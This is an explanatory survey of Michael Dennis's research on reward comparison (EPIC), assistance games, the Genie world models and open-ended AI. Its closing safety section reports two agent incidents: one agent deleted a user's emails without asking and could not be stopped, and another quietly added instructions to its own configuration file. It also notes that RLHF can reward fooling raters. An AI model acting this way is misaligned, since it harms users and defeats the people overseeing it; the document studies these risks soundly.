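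Chess is a weak example of this. A short program can play perfectly by searching the whole game tree and picking the best move. No computer could run it, but the thesis deliberately sets problems of computation aside. The worst-case objective is also weaker than it seems. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a policy that draws every game meets the standard, even if it draws against beginners. If White can force a win, every policy for Black is equally bad in the worst case, so the objective gives no basis for preferring one to another.

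Rock-paper-scissors supports the conclusion better. An agent that is certain its opponent plays at random has no reason to prefer any policy, and may play rock every time, which an observant opponent will exploit. A worst-case agent has to randomise. But the argument works only where preparing for the worst barely reduces performance in ordinary cases. It also concerns what is practical to write down, and leaves open whether a more elaborate prior could produce the same behaviour.

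Self-referential claims raise an old problem in decision theory. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent learns that its opponent will play the same strategy as it does. On the *agent-referential* reading, this stays true whatever the agent considers doing, so the agent cooperates, because cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1. This parallels evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. On the *strategy-referential* reading, the claim is about the strategy the agent will in fact play. The opponent's move is then fixed, so the agent defects, because defecting always gains a point. This reading parallels causal decision theory, which counts only what the action brings about.

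Philosophers usually illustrate this dispute with perfect clones and infallible predictors, but Dennis points out that ordinary advice can raise it too. A driver's repair plan is initially unrelated to the state of the engine, but once the driver believes that the plan will fail, choosing a plan becomes evidence about the engine.

The strategy-referential reading is circular, because the belief shapes the strategy and the strategy determines what the claim means. Dennis proves that a consistent combination of belief and strategy exists in finite problems if, for every strategy, the claim is true in some world, and if the set of strategies and worlds that satisfy the claim includes its limit points. The proof follows Nash's proof that games have equilibria. A second theorem adds a condition that excludes cases like the prisoner's dilemma, where a claim makes a worse strategy look better. It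 shows that the agent-referential reading then yields behaviour that the strategy-referential reading also allows. An agent may still fail to reach a consistent belief by ordinary updating, and either of two contradictory claims can come true if the agent believes it.

Dennis suggests using such claims for safety, for instance by building an agent that believes "I am unlikely to be correct when I ignore direct commands". Another agent could doubt its choice of goal wherever training left the goal ambiguous, as it did for the mouse in the cheese mazes. The thesis presents these ideas as directions for research, and its experiments test only PAIRED.

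### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A designer who has learned a reward function from human data needs to know how close it is to the right one. Designers usually check by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. They may then reject a good reward function because the training went badly. They may also accept a bad one because the policy happens to behave well. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, an agent that has learned the order A, C, B will still go to A. The mistake appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

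In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for comparing reward functions directly. This is difficult because reward functions that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state.

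EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here a is the action taken, E is an average, and S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation, and multiplying either reward function by a positive constant does not change it.

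A world with two states, "out" and "goal", is small enough to check by hand. R₁ gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the goal. R₂ doubles R₁ and adds shaping, with γ = 0.5, Φ(out) = 0 and Φ(goal) = 4. The averages weight all four moves equally.

| Move | R₁ | R₂ | C(R₁) | C(R₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| out → out | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| out → goal | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| goal → out | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
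| goal → goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

R₂ seems to penalize leaving the goal and give no reward for staying there. The Pearson distance between the raw columns is 0.38, but in standard form the second function is exactly twice the first, so the EPIC distance is 0.

The paper's main theorem limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function. If an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A, then

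regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make often. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, but it is very loose. In a grid with nine states and four actions, uniform coverage can give a K of 324. With γ at 0.99, rewards of overall size 1 and an EPIC distance of 0.01, the bound is 5,184, although no policy could lose more than 200 if each reward lies between −1 and 1. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

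In experiments, EPIC measured a distance below 0.001 between equivalent hand-written rewards, while two alternative measures gave 0.56 and 0.58 for one such pair. The researchers then learned reward functions in a maze and trained new policies on them, in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows the distance from the true reward with coverage from random movement and from a mixture of random and expert movement. Returns closer to zero are better.

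| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | Return in the new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

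For the four learned functions, a small EPIC distance predicted a good policy. Gleave and colleagues designed the last function, Mirage, to produce a misleadingly small distance. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement hardly ever reaches that spot, so EPIC ranked Mirage closest to the true reward, although policies trained on it failed. Measuring the distance with mixed coverage revealed the difference. Regret-based training has the same weakness with rare levels, because a method can detect errors only in situations it samples.

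Critics have also objected to how EPIC averages. Because it draws states independently, it evaluates a learned reward function on impossible moves, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these moves lie outside the function's training data, where its values are unreliable. The paper's alternative, DARD, averages only over moves the environment allows. Gleave and colleagues had included impossible moves on purpose, because those moves might become possible in a new environment. DARD gives up that generality and has no regret bound.

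*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-wrote but Dennis did not, makes a deeper criticism of EPIC. EPIC's theorem covers only optimal policies, which real training seldom finds. *STARC* shows that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret for arbitrary pairs of policies. EPIC also treats some equivalent reward functions as different. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either is equivalent to a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails, but EPIC separates the two. STARC metrics treat them as equal. They also bound worst-case regret from above and below, so any other metric that does so can differ from them only by constant factors. In experiments, they tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC and DARD did.

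Gleave and colleagues observed that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem because each metric applies to one environment whose dynamics are known. It is better for judging a reward function in a known simulator. EPIC is still useful when the deployment environment is unknown, if its coverage is broad enough.

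### Assistance instead of reward learning

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and nine co-authors including Dennis, Dragan and Russell, questions the separation between learning a reward function and acting on it. In *reward learning*, a system first infers a reward function from human feedback, then optimises that fixed function. In *assistance*, the human is part of the environment and the true reward is a hidden part of it, so a single policy both learns what the human wants and acts on it.

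The human and the assistant share a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that only the human knows. The assistant starts with a prior over θ and chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far. Shah and colleagues showed that if the human's policy is fixed, the problem reduces to a standard single-agent problem with hidden information. Reward learning in which the system may ask questions is the special case of this setup where the system asks all its questions before taking any other action.

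The paper's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is away. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Suppose the dough takes 20 minutes, filling and baking take 40, and Alice will be back in 20 (these times are invented). A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can wait for her and serve the right pie after 80 minutes, or guess and serve what is probably the wrong pie after 60. An assistive robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, asks Alice when she returns, and serves the right pie after 60.

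This is an example of planning around feedback that has yet to arrive. The paper describes two other behaviours that follow from merging learning and action. An assistive robot asks only questions whose answers affect what it does next, so it need not ask how to dispose of wormy apples unless it finds a worm. It also learns from what people do normally. If Alice gets out the blueberries, the robot can infer which filling she wants. A system that alternates between learning and acting could show some of this behaviour too, so the paper's case is strongest against a strict separation of the two.

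The main drawback that Shah and colleagues acknowledge is computational, because planning under uncertainty about the reward is much harder than optimising a known one. Assistance also needs a prior over what people might want and a model of how they act on those wants. If the model is wrong, the robot will misinterpret Alice's behaviour however carefully it reasons. The designer has to specify a model of the human instead of a reward function, and Dennis's thesis lists "the correct human model" among what researchers find hardest to specify.

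For years, researchers tried assistance only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled it to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one. Russell and Dragan co-wrote the paper, but Dennis did not.

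A standard RL algorithm learned little, probably because it had to learn the goal and how to help at the same time, from a noisy reward that also depended on the human's actions. AssistanceZero separates these tasks by training a neural network to predict rewards and the human's next actions, then using the predictions to search ahead, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it with a simulated human on houses not used in training.

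| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best standard RL version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also significantly reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections. When it built the walls one block too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

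Laidlaw and colleagues would like to train language models with assistance instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF can reward a model for fooling its raters, whereas an assistant's score depends on what the person really wants. But training in Minecraft used a known set of houses and an exact score for every block, and nobody has an equivalent for the goals people bring to a chatbot.

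*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026 by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again without Dennis, studies a human and an assistant who interact T times. The human sees the state of the world, and the assistant sees only what the human does. The paper measures *assistance regret*, which compares the pair's total score with that of the best joint policies in hindsight. It gives the first provably efficient algorithms for this setting. They guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best score, about 63 percent, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the human and the assistant share a string of random numbers, the rate improves to T^(1/2). Guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable in the worst case, though particular tasks may be much easier.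 The guarantee assumes that the human follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people may not do.

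## Open-ended AI at Google DeepMind

The adversary in PAIRED can rearrange walls but cannot add a door or a staircase, because a programmer decided in advance what a maze could contain. A *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what follows from an action, might remove that limit. With enough training video, it could generate environments that nobody programmed. At DeepMind, Dennis worked on the first two versions of a world model called Genie. He also co-wrote a paper arguing that AI cannot surpass people's general abilities unless it keeps producing things that are new to people.

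### Learning controls from video

A simulator has to link actions to their effects, but internet videos of games rarely record which buttons the players pressed. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn a set of controls from the video frames alone. The team trained it on 30,000 hours of video from 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a landscape seen from the side.

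Genie has three parts. The *video tokenizer* compresses each frame into a grid of tokens, each one of 1,024 possible codes, so the rest of the system has far less data to process than if it used raw pixels.

The *latent action model* supplies the missing controls. In training, its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and represents the change between them as one of eight codes. A decoder tries to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. A code carries only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture, so it is most useful for recording what the earlier frames don't reveal. If a character is standing on a ledge, the decoder can already predict the ledge and the background, but not whether the character will jump. Nothing in the training forces a code to match a button, but in practice each code had much the same effect in different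 scenes. The researchers compare working out these effects to learning the buttons on a new controller.

The *dynamics model* has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters. It predicts the next frame's tokens from the earlier tokens and actions. To play, a person supplies a starting image and picks an action, numbered from 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame, the tokenizer turns the prediction back into a picture, and the person picks another action.

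Genie could turn hand-drawn sketches and photographs into playable scenes, although it was trained only on game videos. A smaller version, trained on videos of robot arms without any record of the commands the arms received, learned consistent controls for the arm and learned how a bag of chips deforms.

Bruce and colleagues also tested whether the learned controls could help to train an agent. They used the latent action model to assign action codes to videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data, and trained a policy to predict those codes. With as few as 200 labelled examples to translate the codes into real button presses, the policy matched one trained on the expert's recorded actions. But the agent played the real CoinRun, so the test provides little evidence about whether Genie's own worlds are good for training agents.

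In 2024, Genie generated those worlds at about one frame per second and could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at its training speed. Dennis was one of six equal contributors and, according to the paper, worked on the dynamics model, scaling, metrics, the playable demo and infrastructure. According to SXSW London, Parker-Holder started the project in 2022, and it won a best paper award at ICML.

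### Later versions

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved from 2D games to 3D worlds that a person or an agent explores with a keyboard and mouse. The model can redraw parts of a scene correctly after they have been out of view, and can play out different actions from the same opening frame. The credits list Dennis as a contributor, but not as a key contributor.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) added real-time play at 24 frames per second and let users change the weather or introduce characters by typing. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on 27 October 2026, with sound, more realistic physics and steering by Google's Gemini models. Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) opened it to eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers. But according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, continuous play is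 limited to about a minute, less than Genie 3's few minutes, and objects can still shift or drift.

| Version | Announced | Worlds | Speed | Duration | Dennis credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | February 2024 | 2D | About 1 frame per second | 16 frames of memory | Yes |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D | Real time at reduced quality | Up to a minute | Yes |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 3D, with typed events | 24 frames per second | A few minutes | No |
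| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 3D, with sound and live editing | Real time | About a minute | No |

### Generated worlds as training levels

In unsupervised environment design, a world model could generate each level from a prompt. PAIRED's adversary would write prompts instead of placing blocks, and its two agents would start from the same opening frame. An algorithm like ACCEL could add ice to a path instead of adding a wall to a maze.

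RL in virtual environments already improves AI systems at mathematics, coding and computer use. In *Open-Ended Discovery via Setter-Solver Games*, a talk at the University of Texas, Dennis (2025) said that Genie opens a similar path for physical tasks. In a setter-solver game, one player sets problems and the other learns to solve them. The talk is about extending these games beyond self-play, which was critical for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo but works poorly outside symmetric settings. In Go, both players have the same task, so a slightly stronger opponent is automatically a useful challenge. A setter has a different task from the solver and may do best by setting problems that teach the solver nothing, as the minimax adversary did when it walled off the goal.

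A generated world also lacks a score. A maze program can detect when the agent reaches the goal, but Genie 3 only simulates the results of the agent's actions and has no information about the agent's goal. A second learned model could judge whether the agent has succeeded, but this would bring back the problem of wrong reward functions, because an adversary searching for high regret could select worlds where the second model is wrong. Simulation errors could also create false regret. If a door disappears when an agent looks away, one agent may get through by luck while the other fails, and the algorithm will record regret even though there is nothing to learn.

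In DeepMind's demonstrations of Genie 2 and 3, researchers put SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, into generated worlds and gave it tasks such as opening the red door or the blue one. SIMA could act in these worlds, but the demonstrations do not show how much an agent would learn from a regret-based curriculum of such worlds.

### A definition of open-endedness

A program that scatters blocks at random can produce new mazes forever, so an endless supply of levels is not enough to make a system open-ended. In the ICML position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), joint first authors Edward Hughes and Dennis and their colleagues tried to define what else is needed.

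They define open-endedness using a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, theorems or policies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E denote an average over chance. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions.

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

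Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning, an artifact that is harder to predict will always appear later. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always makes later ones easier to predict. In an invented example, the error in predicting aircraft design number T after seeing the first t designs is T − t. Someone who has seen ten designs has an error of 5 on the fifteenth and 10 on the twentieth, so the designs are novel. After they see five more, their error on the twentieth falls from 10 to 5, so the designs are also learnable.

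Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two televisions, neither of which is open-ended. One shows random static. Once a viewer learns that every pixel value is equally likely, the static holds no more surprises, so it is not novel. The other switches at random between unrelated channels. It keeps surprising the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so it is not learnable.

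Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the observer. A mouse could not learn from a series of new aircraft designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. An engineering student could find them both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the observers who matter most, and they allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence", which Dennis co-wrote, counts AlphaGo as open-ended, though only within Go. It treats the successive policies AlphaGo produced in training as the system's artifacts. These policies were novel because they won with moves that professionals would rarely have chosen. People could also learn from them, and those who studied them played better against the program. AlphaGo then found new policies that beat those people too.

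AdA, a broader DeepMind agent, learns games in simulated 3D worlds. It draws its training tasks from 25 billion variants, with a curriculum that favours the tasks it can learn most from. It kept acquiring new skills for about a month, and then the novelty began to fade. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to both the limited range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. Worlds from a model like Genie could help widen the range of tasks but would not address the network's size.

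Hughes and colleagues judge that *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, are not open-ended if they train on a fixed dataset. An observer who had modelled all of that data would eventually find nothing new in the output. No human could model all of it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that a foundation model may seem open-ended to people because human memory is limited. Their judgement therefore depends on an observer quite unlike humans, although they give human observers priority. They also cite language models' failures at planning, but that evidence comes from early models and is a poor guide to those of 2026.

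These judgments are all informal, since nobody measured an observer's prediction error. Taken literally, the conditions would be almost impossible to verify, because novelty concerns an unlimited future and a single artifact that left the observer more confused would violate learnability. The definition is more useful for getting people to specify the observer and how long the novelty must last.

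### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

The argument in the paper's title starts from the definition of artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that would do a wide range of tasks better than any human. People continually discover and invent things, so a system that surpassed them would have to do so as well.

This argument is convincing if research is one of the tasks, but it doesn't establish open-endedness in the paper's full sense. A system could outdo human researchers for 50 years without producing novelty forever. It could also make discoveries that no human can follow, in which case it would be superhuman but fail the learnability condition for human observers. The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended *to humans* is therefore partly a claim about what kind of AI people should want.

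Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that improvement from scaling up foundation models on passive data, meaning data collected in advance, would soon plateau short of superhuman intelligence. One reason is that high-quality text and images may run out. Another is that discovery depends on experience. A scientist makes a guess, tests it and uses the result to choose the next test, but books and papers seldom record that process in full. Hughes and colleagues accept that a dataset sufficient for superhuman intelligence could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. They suggest four overlapping ways for a model to gather its own data: RL, self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary search.

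Later progress does not test this prediction cleanly, because developers now combine passive data with RL, so no one can tell from the resulting models what passive data alone would have achieved.

Some evidence suggests that passive data still has a lot to offer. Genie learned from recorded video, and its training error fell with each increase in the size of its dynamics model, from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. In Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026), DeepMind's Raia Hadsell says the company's main lesson is that a large model with enough data from a complex system learns its underlying patterns. Hadsell's examples include weather and biology, where a shortage of text matters little. This evidence counts against a general plateau, though a model can get better at prediction without making discoveries.

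Systems that learn from their own attempts fit the paper's argument better. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, describes a method in which a language model changes a program and an automatic grader scores each version, so the search can build on the best results so far. Hughes and colleagues had already pointed to FunSearch, which found new results in pure mathematics this way. Even if the language model learned from fixed data, the search produces new data.

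But people choose the problem and write the grader. A system can make a major discovery this way without being open-ended, since it needs only a hard problem and a reliable way to check answers. These successes support the claim that experience matters, but they are weaker evidence that a system must also invent its own problems. *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (Air Street Press, 2025) covers a talk in which Hughes presented inventing problems as the next step. A 2026 Air Street Press profile of Raileanu still describes a gap between systems that look capable in short bursts and those that keep learning.

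### Keeping people in control

Hughes and colleagues devote much of their paper to safety. They argue that people must be able to understand what an open-ended system makes and direct what it makes next. They write that a powerful system that fails on these points "is not one we should be striving to build".

Their argument that people must be able to understand what the system produces follows from the definition of open-endedness. If the artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, people can no longer oversee the system, and it also stops being open-ended for them. Safety and usefulness would therefore require the same work, such as automated tools for interpreting the system or designs that teach people as they go. But the overlap is only partial, because a recipe for a dangerous pathogen could be both novel and learnable.

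Open-ended systems are harder to direct than ordinary RL agents. An engineer can correct an ordinary agent by changing its reward function, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change. Without direction, it might produce large numbers of obscure theorems or useless proteins. It would also have to bring important surprises to people's attention, since nobody can ask for a result they haven't imagined. Even when the objective is clear, experts leave many requirements unstated. *AI Finds A Way* gives an example from research on controlling a fusion reactor with RL, where any nuclear scientist takes it for granted that nobody should run a machine at its physical breaking point.

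Dennis's thesis is about unstated assumptions of this kind, and MATS lists safe and controllable open-ended systems among his current interests. The 2024 paper suggests that if open-ended systems could be made as easy to direct as single agents, work on objectives that keep people in control, including research from Russell's group, might apply to them too. It describes doing this without losing open-endedness as an unsolved problem.

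Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper presented at ICML in 2026, think this discussion of safety was too brief. They adopt the same definition of open-endedness but argue that researchers must deal with the risks before large-scale deployment. Their main concern is that a safety check goes out of date. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A, and ε the most harm that is acceptable. A check fails if, for some t < t′ < t*,

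Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε but Rₜ(A at t*) > ε.

For example, an inspector might approve a system's first hundred designs even though the thousandth will be dangerous. The formula covers only dangers that the inspector would recognise if shown the later design. Worse designs, whose dangers the inspector could not recognise, would still pass.

Sheth and colleagues support their case with incidents involving OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory-saving mechanism dropped an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, which nobody noticed for two weeks. The second case fits their argument better because the agent changed the rules meant to guide it. The first is a memory failure that could affect any long-running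 agent, open-ended or not. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that today's agents show only early signs of open-endedness.

The two papers disagree mainly about timing. Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together, partly because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. They expect that some problems cannot be foreseen, so they want safety measures that grow stronger with each failure. That approach works only if people survive the failures and can reverse the damage, which supports Sheth and colleagues' caution about deployment. But a check before deployment cannot be enough either if approval goes out of date as a system changes, and Sheth and colleagues also call for oversight that adapts over time.
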